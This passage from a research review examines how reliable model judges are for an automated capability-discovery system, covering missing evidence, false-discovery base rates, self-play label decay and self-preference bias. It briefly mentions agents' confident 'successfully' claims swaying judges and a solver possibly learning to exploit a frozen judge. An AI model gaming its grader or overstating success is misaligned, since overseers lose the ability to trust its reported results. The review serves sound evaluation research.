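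Lack of information does not seem to explain this. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 with the full record. With the official task specification added it scored 0.63, and with the agent's closing message removed from the record it scored 0.64. The sample had only about 300 records, so these differences may be chance, but it is striking that taking text away helped at least as much as adding it. Advani also found that three of the judges rated records with words such as "successfully" as much more complete, whatever the database showed. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the records did contain usable signs of failure. (It learned the vocabulary of its own domain, and did much worse when moved from the airline to the shop or back.)

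ACD's subjects can give answers as confident as those of agents that issue refunds. GPT-4o's description of the pyramid is orderly and gives exact measurements throughout, which may have helped it pass.

### What the judge needs to see

Better reasoning can't reveal an error that leaves no trace in the text the judge reads. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. A scripted agent followed the correct procedure, and a program then planted a single fault in copies of its work, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty copies, the final reply to the customer was identical to the original.

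A fairly small judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals of the same runs exactly as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 clean runs.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it still flagged faulty runs more often than clean ones, but the gap shrank from 100 percentage points to 69. The judge that checked every step was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription, and the judge missed 41 of them.

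ACD's judge is not given the subject's reasoning, so it cannot detect a correct answer reached by a faulty method. When a task is repeated five times, a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed every time, but a faulty method that happens to work on the task will.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports the largest recent test of what a judge needs to see. Using public datasets with known errors, they gave the same judge the same answers with and without the material the answers had to be consistent with. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not allow an estimate. The sources gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only the reply, but flagged the reply when it could also read the sources.

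Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges on 1,100 factual claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

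How far this carries over to ACD depends on the task. When a task asks the subject to interpret a real law, the judge can rely only on its own memory of that law, and a better model may not help much. For a sum or a logic puzzle, the instructions contain everything needed to check the answer, and the hard part for the judge is working it out. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to errors whose evidence lies outside the answer.

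Extra material can also make a judge worse. On news summaries, the judge scored 0.769 with the original article. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct summary written by a person, the score dropped to 0.618 because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. One good summary can include facts that another leaves out, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the added summary as errors. Chae and colleagues' judge made a similar mistake when the official reply was short.

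The result was the opposite on questions with a single correct answer, where the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. ACD's scientist should therefore put the answer in the criteria for an algebra problem, but not supply a reference story for a writing task. The answer also has to be right. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

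A misinformed judge does more damage if a model acts on its reports. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers to tasks with strict requirements on matters such as length and format. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, 70% after revision with feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% after revision with no feedback. The comparison with ACD is loose, because ACD's scientist revises tasks rather than answers and its judge does see the instructions. But a false verdict during drafting also gives the scientist a reason to change a sound task.

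These results deserve some caution. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 81 predictions that they later tested, and only 32 met the numerical standard they had set. The difference between judging with and without the source appeared for all three judges, but the findings on reference answers come from one summary dataset and one question dataset.

### Why five attempts do not remove the error

ACD's five attempts protect against errors that vary between attempts, but many of the errors described above repeat because the instructions, criteria, judge's prompt and scoring code stay the same. If the scorer accepts only "Cat. Lazy The Over...", for example, a subject that reads the instruction literally fails all five attempts, and ACD records a failure mode.

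The size of the effect depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. A judge that passes 20% of wrong answers at random mislabels only about 6% of the tasks that the subject can't do. If the judge instead passes every wrong answer on a fifth of those tasks and none on the others, its error rate per answer is still 20%, but it mislabels 20% of the tasks. Using fifty attempts per task instead of five would not lower that figure.

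Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each record, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority verdict. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three runs flagged the record, so no rule for combining the votes could have caught the fault. ACD has a small advantage because the subject writes a new answer each time, so an error that depends on the wording of one answer may not recur, although an error that comes from the task, the criteria or the code will.

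### How rare results fill up with errors

A judge can be right about most answers and still be wrong about many of the failures it reports. Suppose 120 of 1,000 attempts fail, and the judge catches 70% of those failures but also marks 5% of the successes as failures. It judges 92% of the attempts correctly, but 44 of the 128 failures it reports are actually successes.

- Of the 880 true successes, it wrongly fails 44.
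- Of the 120 true failures, it correctly fails 84.

In a made-up example, a judge that is right about 92% of the attempts reports 128 failures, of which 44 (34%) are false. ACD's judge fared worse in a survey, where participants passed 59% of the answers it had failed.

When a capability is rare, a larger share of the reported discoveries are false. Suppose that 2% of tasks reveal a capability, and that the judge reports it in 90% of those tasks and wrongly reports it in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tasks, 20 reveal the capability, and the judge reports it in 18 of them. The judge also reports it in 98 of the other 980, so 98 of the 116 reported discoveries, or 84%, are false.

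In general, if a share *r* of tasks reveals the capability, the judge detects it at rate *d* and gives false successes at rate *f*, then

share of false discoveries = (1 − *r*)*f* / ((1 − *r*)*f* + *rd*)

When *r* is small, *f* matters far more than *d*. Perfect detection would lower the share of false discoveries only from 84% to 83%. For at least half of the discoveries to be real, the judge must pass fewer than about 1.8% of undeserving attempts. For nine in ten to be real, it must pass fewer than about 0.2%.

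If the errors were independent, requiring three passes in five attempts would cut the false success rate from 10% to just under 0.9%, and the share of discoveries that are false from 84% to about 30%. If the same errors recur on every attempt, that share stays at 84%.

It is also hard to show that a judge's error rate is low enough. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct. For the judge that saw only the request and the reply, 9% of flags would be correct.

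### Choosing the surprises

ACD's final report makes this problem worse because it favors results that are unlikely to be true. For each cluster, the scientist chooses up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures. Its prompt suggests choosing complex tasks that the subject handled well and simple tasks that it unexpectedly failed.

In the first calculation, 12% of all attempts truly failed, but on tasks that look simple the true failure rate may be only 2%. The same judge would then report 14 real failures and 49 false ones per 1,000 attempts, so 78% of the reported failures on these tasks would be false, compared with 34% overall. The share is higher because there are fewer real failures to find, even though the judge makes errors at the same rates.

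Surprising successes have a similar problem. Participants in the survey passed far fewer answers on tasks they rated as difficult, while the judge passed about the same share at every level of difficulty. Either the judge was too lenient on hard tasks, or the participants could not recognize good answers to them. Either way, successes on hard tasks have the least human support, and they are also the ones the scientist is told to look for.

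The scientist is then prompted to explain why each chosen success or failure is surprising and what it shows about the subject, but not to check whether the verdict is correct. If the verdict is wrong, the report will contain a plausible explanation of something that did not happen.

Lu and colleagues chose the examples in their paper by hand. They had first asked survey participants which results were surprising, but the participants chose about 37% of them, too many to be useful. They also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, and it sometimes picked trivial successes. An expert selecting by hand can notice a bad verdict, but this method still favours results that look unlikely, and the pyramid and the missing cat both got through. Lu and colleagues also ran a web search for each example to rule out answers that the model had memorized, but this would not have exposed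 a wrong verdict.

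## Can a judge grade an answer it could not produce?

In two of ACD's three main runs, GPT-4o judged its own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may not notice that its solution is wrong. Lu and colleagues rely on the premise that recognizing a correct solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of some tasks, and a judge can grade those even if it couldn't have done them. But code can score most of those tasks, and on many other tasks judges are much less accurate when grading questions they would have got wrong themselves.

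### Where checking is easier than solving

Sudoku is the usual example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but a checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the starting digits are unchanged. Factoring a number is similar. Trying the prime numbers in order finds a factor of 8,051 on the 23rd attempt, with 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

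Both answers contain everything needed to check them, but a wrong answer to the same task may not. If the subject says that 8,051 is prime, the judge has nothing to multiply and must find a factor itself to refute this. Likewise, if the subject says that a Sudoku has no solution, the judge must find one. A judge can therefore be good at confirming correct answers and poor at rejecting wrong ones, which leads to false successes if it passes whatever it can't refute.

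A judge has less to help it check a long calculation. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from accounting. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the company's 2023 accounts. The simplified rule for low-value assets lets the company spread the total of $21,000 evenly over 24 months. Nine of those months fall in 2023, so the expense is 21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875. By the end of 2023 the company has paid only $3,000, so it must record the other $4,875 as owed.

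To check an answer of just "$4,875", a judge has to apply the right rule and do the calculation itself. An answer based on the wrong rule would look just as professional. If the subject shows its working, the judge can at least check each step, but ACD's judge sees only what the subject writes after the answer marker.

Legal answers are harder still to judge, because the steps themselves are open to dispute. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes three models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human assessments. Models can grade some legal answers, though. In Chae and colleagues' study of fire-safety regulations,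 GPT-4o caught nearly all the wrong answers, but it had the official reply to compare them with.

ACD's scientist models often ask for an invented language, such as one for creatures that live in dark water. The judge can check whether a sample sentence follows the grammar set out in the answer, which is easier than inventing the grammar. But no outside fact settles whether the language suits the creatures, so the judge has little basis for failing an answer that is consistent with itself.

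The premise may also partly hold for ordinary open-ended work, since many readers can recognize a good story they couldn't write. It is less clear that this applies to language models, which write fluent stories on demand.

The premise therefore holds most clearly for tasks such as Sudoku and factoring, where a short program can check the answer. If the scientist uses code to grade those tasks, as ACD intends, the judge grades only the remaining tasks, where the premise is weakest.

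### Questions the judge got wrong itself

Krumdick and colleagues tested the premise directly by having the same models answer 200 questions and grade answers to them. Forty of the questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers to these 40 questions, and 15 of the answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3. The researchers corrected the 15 by hand.

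The other 160 questions, including the one about the telephones, formed a new benchmark on business and finance. Experts wrote the questions and the reference answers, and each question took about an hour to produce.

Six models each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer against the reference and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. They also made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

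Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded once without a reference, once with its own answer as the reference, and once with the human-written reference. Because every judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong.

When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair without a reference, its kappa with the human graders was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the rest. If the correct answer came first as often as second, GPT-4o picked it in about 89% and 65% of pairs respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

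When GPT-4o received the human-written reference, its kappa on the questions it gets wrong rose to 0.83. The questions, the answers and the judge were all unchanged, so most of the drop in kappa must come from not knowing the correct answer rather than from those questions being harder for any judge to grade.

In ACD, the judges grade one answer at a time, and they did worse in this format. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders in this format.

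| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: own answer as reference | Judge was wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
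| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On the questions they had got wrong, all five judges were close to chance without a reference and far above it with one. The fairest comparisons are between different references for the same questions, because kappa is sensitive to how common correct answers are, and they are probably rarer on the questions a judge got wrong. That may be why GPT-4o with a human reference seems to do better on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

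GPT-4o's 0.16 equals the kappa from ACD's survey, but the match means little because the survey's participants made many mistakes and the first figure has a margin of error of ±0.14. Still, the low agreement in ACD is what one would expect if GPT-4o was grading many tasks near the limit of its own ability.

An overall agreement rate can hide how much worse a judge does when it doesn't know the answer. If GPT-4o picks the correct answer in 89% of pairs when it knows the answer and in 65% when it doesn't, and it doesn't know the answer to 30% of the questions, its overall rate is 82%. But its rate is still 65% on that 30%, which are the questions that matter most to a discovery system.

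### What a reference answer is worth

A good reference helped more than a better judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human graders more when it had high-quality references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. The advantage comes mainly from hard questions. On the questions each judge had answered wrong, Qwen with human references reached a kappa of 0.56, against 0.13 for GPT-4o with its own answers as references, though the two sets of questions differ because the judges made different mistakes. In the pairwise format, on questions each judge could answer, GPT-4o with its own references scored higher than Qwen, 0.86 to 0.78.

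A model can write the reference if a person checks it. Krumdick and colleagues also tried answers written by GPT-4o that human graders had confirmed as correct, and these worked nearly as well as the human-written ones. An expert who would need an hour to write a question and its answer may need much less time to confirm a model's answer.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. When the researchers supplied one, the judges marked many correct answers wrong. An unrelated reference, taken from another question, did not have this effect. Judges sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway, but they did not do so reliably. In ACD, the scientist would have to write any reference itself. If the scientist is also the subject, a wrong reference may match the subject's wrong answer.

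All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would answer many more of these questions correctly, so they should grade them better, but these figures don't measure how well current models grade the questions they still get wrong. The gap also didn't shrink steadily with ability among the five judges. In the pairwise format without a reference, kappa dropped by 0.48 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.44 for the much smaller Qwen. GPT-4o's main advantage was answering more of the finance questions correctly, 68% against 46% for each of the other two.

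For ACD, whether the judge could do the task itself matters more than the judge's age. If the same model is subject and judge, replacing it with a better one also moves the search to harder tasks, and the failures worth finding are by definition tasks the judge can't do. Grading is easier when the judge is clearly stronger than the subject. For example, GPT-4o could probably answer many of the questions on which it graded Llama3-8B.

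### When a model writes the answer key as well

Self-play training tests these ideas over a longer period. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers them, and the answers the system marks as correct become training data for the next round. ACD doesn't train a model on its verdicts, so its errors can't build up in the same way. But self-play shows what can happen when a model sets the questions, supplies the answer key and keeps looking for harder questions without human checks.

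Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a *challenger* that writes mathematics questions and a *solver* that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers match, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the question is at the edge of the solver's ability. The system then keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and trains the solver to give the label.

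A majority vote is a good label only if the solver is usually right. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer with probability *q* and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With nine votes, the label is correct 98% of the time if *q* is 0.8, 73% if *q* is 0.6 and 27% if *q* is 0.4. The vote does better when the mistakes vary, because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. But the challenger's reward favours questions on which the solver's answers are divided, where the vote is least reliable.

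Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63% as the questions became harder. The first-round solver got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third. No version of the solver got more than 50.5% of the third set right, so voting still helped, but not enough to keep the labels accurate.

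These figures are based on the assumption that GPT-4o is always right. It surely made more mistakes as the questions got harder, and those mistakes may account for some of the apparent decline. But GPT-4o and the solver may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer, which would make the labels look better than they were.

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions about images and found a similar decline in estimated accuracy, from 72% to 65% to 61%. It also used a model, ChatGLM-Flash, to make the estimates.

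In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), human raters checked labels for 500 generated questions about images. They found that 18% of the labels from a model judge were wrong, only a modest improvement on the 24% from majority vote. The models trained in the study were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The raters found 94% of answers correct when a program computed them and the model only had to confirm one small fact at a time, such as whether a mug in the picture is blue. This suggests that a model that is poor at answering a question may still be able to check parts of the answer, if someone has divided it up.

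Models can learn from flawed labels for a while. In R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, even as the labels got worse, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. The benchmarks have their own answer keys, so these scores don't depend on a model's judgment.

### Bad questions that look difficult

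A label can also be wrong because the question has no correct answer. In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues examined questions from five rounds of R-Zero. They counted a question as invalid if it was ill-posed, for instance because it left out a condition or contradicted itself. In samples of 200 questions per round, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

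R-Zero's filter was meant to help with this. Huang and colleagues argued that when very few answers match the label, the question is often ambiguous, so discarding it improves the data. But the filter also discards questions on which nearly all the answers match, and many of those are sound questions that the solver finds easy. An ill-posed question can split the solver's answers as a moderately hard one does, because different attempts fill in the missing condition differently.

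By the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, compared with 39.5% before filtering. From these two figures one can work out how strongly the filter favoured bad questions:

(0.7236 / 0.2764) / (0.605 / 0.395) ≈ 1.7

An invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. But the filter had some use, because the model's average mathematics score after training dropped from 49.1 to 47.4 when Huang and colleagues removed it. A filter can select questions of a useful difficulty and still let in too many invalid ones.

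The finding also means that R-Zero's third-round label accuracy of 63% may overstate how many labels were correct. If a question lacks a necessary condition, GPT-4o and the solver may both make the same assumption and reach the same answer. The label then counts as accurate even though the question has no definite answer.

To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after a stronger model had repaired the invalid ones. The second copy averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the first. The repairs probably also made some questions clearer or easier in ways unrelated to validity, but the researchers asked for minimal changes in difficulty, and the invalid questions are the most likely cause of the first copy's lower score.

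In a ten-round run of R-Zero, the model's score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and ended at 34.6, below the 46.2 it had before training. By then the majority vote was correct on only about 2% of the valid questions. Training on bad labels probably made the solver worse, and the worse solver then produced worse labels even for sound questions. Invalid questions can't be the whole explanation, because their share was lower in the tenth round than in the fifth.

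The main weakness of this diagnosis is that it relies on the judgment of one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which decided which questions were valid, repaired the others and supplied the reference answers. GPT-5.6-Sol is far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the questions, so its verdicts deserve more trust than a small model's verdicts on its own work. But the percentages are less precise than the two decimal places in 27.64% suggest. The benchmark scores are better evidence that something went wrong.

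ACD could drift in the same direction, because its scientist can also make tasks harder, and an ill-posed task that the subject keeps failing counts as a failure mode. But the rates are likely to differ, because the scientist checks its drafts for ambiguity, a check R-Zero lacked, and survey participants found most of the tasks clear.

### Attempts to stop the decline

Label quality doesn't always fall as questions get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, a method in which a model starts with a small set of easy questions with known answers, then labels harder ones in stages. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds of increasingly difficult questions. Given answers to only the easy questions that made up 10% of the data, the model did better than one trained in the usual way on the fully labeled data.

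EasyRL differs from R-Zero in two ways that probably matter. Its first labels are known to be correct, so the model starts with reliable examples of right answers. The model also labels questions from an existing collection instead of writing its own, so it can't add ill-posed ones. The result suggests that a model's labels don't have to get worse as questions get harder, but it is weaker evidence for systems such as ACD, where the model also writes the questions.

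Li and colleagues kept the self-written questions and taught the solver to reject bad ones. In their system, R-Quest, the solver first trains on examples that GPT-5.6-Sol marked as valid or invalid, with a penalty for rejecting a valid question. During self-play, the solver checks every new question nine times, and the challenger loses reward if most of the checks find a flaw. The system also discourages repeated questions. After ten rounds, the model scored 51.9 in mathematics, 17 points above R-Zero at the same stage and nearly 6 above its own starting point.

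On 297 questions it had not trained on, the solver's balanced accuracy at telling valid questions from invalid ones rose from 64.8% to 72.9% over the ten rounds. By the end it rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions, which implies that it accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. A training system can tolerate losing two good questions in five because it can always write more, but a discovery system might throw away the tasks that reveal something new.

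R-Quest's solver nevertheless became better at spotting flaws during self-play. A version with a frozen validity judge scored 49.9 in mathematics after at most five rounds, against 51.6 for the full system. But some of the solver's training examples came from GPT-5.6-Sol throughout, so it did not learn to recognize bad questions entirely on its own.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge alongside the challenger and the solver. They argue that a fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve, because its scores stop being informative once it can no longer tell the solver's answers apart. But a judge that learned from its own scores would only reinforce its mistakes, so they train it on pairs of answers where how each answer was produced indicates which is better.

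Some pairs compare the solver's answer with the challenger's answer to the same question. The solver's should be better, because its training rewards good answers and the challenger's doesn't. Other pairs compare an answer the solver gives in a single attempt with a combined answer. To produce the combined answer, the challenger splits the question into smaller ones, the solver answers those, and the challenger puts the results together. The combined answer should be better, and it shows the judge work of a higher standard than the solver can yet produce in a single attempt.

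The judge gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score *J*(*x*, *y*), and training reduces

−log σ(*J*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *J*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *y*⁺ is the answer presumed to be better, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the presumed better answer gets a much higher score.

This works only if the answer presumed to be better usually is. Chu and colleagues checked by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders, excluding ties. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first and in about 66% later on. In the first round, it preferred the combined answer to the single attempt in only 21.1% of cases, so by its judgment the presumption was wrong for nearly four in five of those pairs. Splitting up a question helps only if the solver can answer the parts. The combined answer's share passed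 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

The judge was still useful overall. The system improved through all ten rounds, while a version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the frozen judge's limit. The solver may also, or instead, have learned to exploit the frozen judge's weaknesses, which is harder when the judge keeps changing. The trained judge also did better on a separate test of judges unrelated to the self-play questions, which supports Chu and colleagues' explanation.

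The frozen judge limited the system less than one might expect from the argument. On benchmarks with checkable answers, the full system gained 9.5 points over the untrained model and the frozen version gained 7.8. The difference was larger on open-ended tasks, where the gains were 11.2 and 6.8 points. But model judges also score benchmarks of this kind, so part of that difference could come from features that model judges tend to score highly. The solvers and judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and Chu and colleagues did not test larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

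An auditor could also use their pairs to test a judge without human grading. For ACD, the auditor could collect answers whose relative quality can be inferred from how they were produced, for example by a strong and a weak subject, and measure how often the judge gives the better answer the better verdict. But someone would first have to check a sample of the pairs by hand, because in J-Zero's first round a plausible assumption about which answer was better was wrong most of the time.

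## Do judges favour answers from their own model family?

Many judges do, but the size of the effect varies widely between them, and some reported cases are probably guesses by a judge that couldn't tell which answer was better. This matters for ACD because GPT-4o graded both models' answers when Lu and colleagues compared it with Llama3-8B on the same 1,330 task families. If GPT-4o scores its own answers more generously, part of its lead comes from the grading.

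### Three reasons for a higher score

A judge shows *self-preference* if it scores its own model's answers higher than equally good answers from other models. Higher scores alone don't show this, because the model's answers may be better. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards related models, for example if GPT-4o overrates answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. General leniency is a separate fault, where a judge passes bad answers regardless of which model wrote them. ACD's human survey can't distinguish leniency from self-preference, because GPT-4o wrote every answer in it.

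If a judge gives its own stories an average of 0.9 and another model's 0.8, the gap may come from quality, from the judge's preference for its own work, or from both. Researchers can separate the two by using questions with known answers and looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Wei-Lin Chen and others did this in 2025 with mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. But ACD mostly needs a judge for tasks without an answer key. For those, researchers either get independent ratings of quality or have every judge grade every model's answers.

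### Adjusting for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used independent ratings. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then scored the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained human raters also scored each answer, and their average served as the measure of its quality, *S*. The researchers then fitted this regression:

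judge's score = *α* + *δ* + *βS* + *γ*·(own answer) + *λ*·(sibling's answer) + *η* + error

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if not. *δ* is the judge's general tendency to give high scores, and *β* measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. *γ* is self-bias, the bonus for the judge's own answers, and *λ* is family bias, the bonus for answers from other models in its family. *α* is a common baseline, and *η* is an adjustment for each of the six qualities. In the researchers' illustration, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to the rival's answer and 0.65 to its own.

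The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source text, where human raters saw little difference between models. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The effects were small in absolute terms. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the self-bias to a score difference of about 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could change a ranking. These two models also showed larger self-bias on logical correctness, which is close to what the judge in ACD has to decide.

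The human ratings are the weak point. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, and agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28. If the ratings miss a real difference in quality, that difference can show up as self-bias in the regression. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from an outside model family, and when they controlled for length.

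### Comparing judges on the same answers

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated family preference by never showing a judge its own answers. They used four families of models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). An answer that won in both orders got 1 point and its rival got 0. If the winner changed with the order, each got 0.5.

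If a judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers, the gap can reflect the strength of those answers as well as bias. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength. Qwen, whose answers were the strongest overall, looks heavily biased by this measure, with support of 0.620 for its own family and an average of 0.460 for the others. Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looks neutral.

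To see why, write the support that judge *j* gives to candidate family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *γ*(*j*, *c*)

where *b* is the candidate's general strength and *γ* is any extra support from this particular judge. For a family *f*, comparing candidates under one judge gives 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + *γ*(*f*, *f*)), which mixes strength with preference. Comparing judges on one candidate gives 4/3 × *γ*(*f*, *f*), because the candidate's strength cancels out.

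| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's average support for the other families | Other judges' average support for it | Lift from own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The lift is the first column minus the third, apart from rounding. It is positive for all four families and averages 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). Llama's lift is the smallest, and the lower bound of its interval is 0.007, so the result is close to that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found no family bias in an earlier version of Llama.

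Awuni and colleagues also found by regression that an answer's odds of winning were 1.31 times as high when the judge came from the same model family, and 1.35 times as high after adjustments for quality, length, style and other factors. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the regression moved the coefficient for a shared family only from 0.370 to 0.382. Measured differences in quality therefore don't explain the effect.

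Differences in the judges' skill might explain some of the lift. A judge that couldn't tell answers apart would give every family about 0.5. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so a Yi judge with no skill would produce a lift of 0.079 without favouring its own family, and the observed lift was 0.076. A Qwen judge that was better at spotting good answers would also produce a lift, because its own family is the strongest. Gemma's lift is harder to explain this way, because its own judge put it above 0.5 and the others put it below. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 0.037 but stayed positive.

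Order effects, by contrast, can hide a judge's preference for its own family. Across the four judges, 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, and a flip counts as 0.5 for each side regardless of any preference. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 0.211, but that subset contains far more of Qwen's judgments than Gemma's, so it isn't a better estimate of the true effect.

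Newer models show larger effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose win rates imply that it placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others placed them at about 4.7. Guessing pulls average placements towards 4.5, the average of a random ranking, so it can't explain a placement of 1.7. It could explain the much smaller gap for Qwen 3.8 27B, which placed its own answers at about 6.7 when the others placed them at 7.0.

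Claude Opus 5 had a lift of only 0.97, but this was nearly the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2 and it ranked them first almost every time. A strong model can therefore appear fairly impartial just because its answers can't move much higher in the ranking.

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It probably marked all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest. A judge using ACD's pass-or-fail format could likewise fail many of its own answers and still favour them over a rival's.

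The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so these results don't show that the judges were medically wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes have been right about an answer that the other seven judges undervalued. The study's family figure of 1.27 places includes each judge's verdicts on its own answers, so it can't separate self-preference from family preference.

### When self-preference is only guessing

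*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies open-ended answers, which are closer to the ones ACD's judge grades. Each judge chose between its own answer and a rival's. The researchers took the win rate each judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate three outside models gave them. The outside models' combined verdict matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test cases, so it is a useful but imprecise standard.

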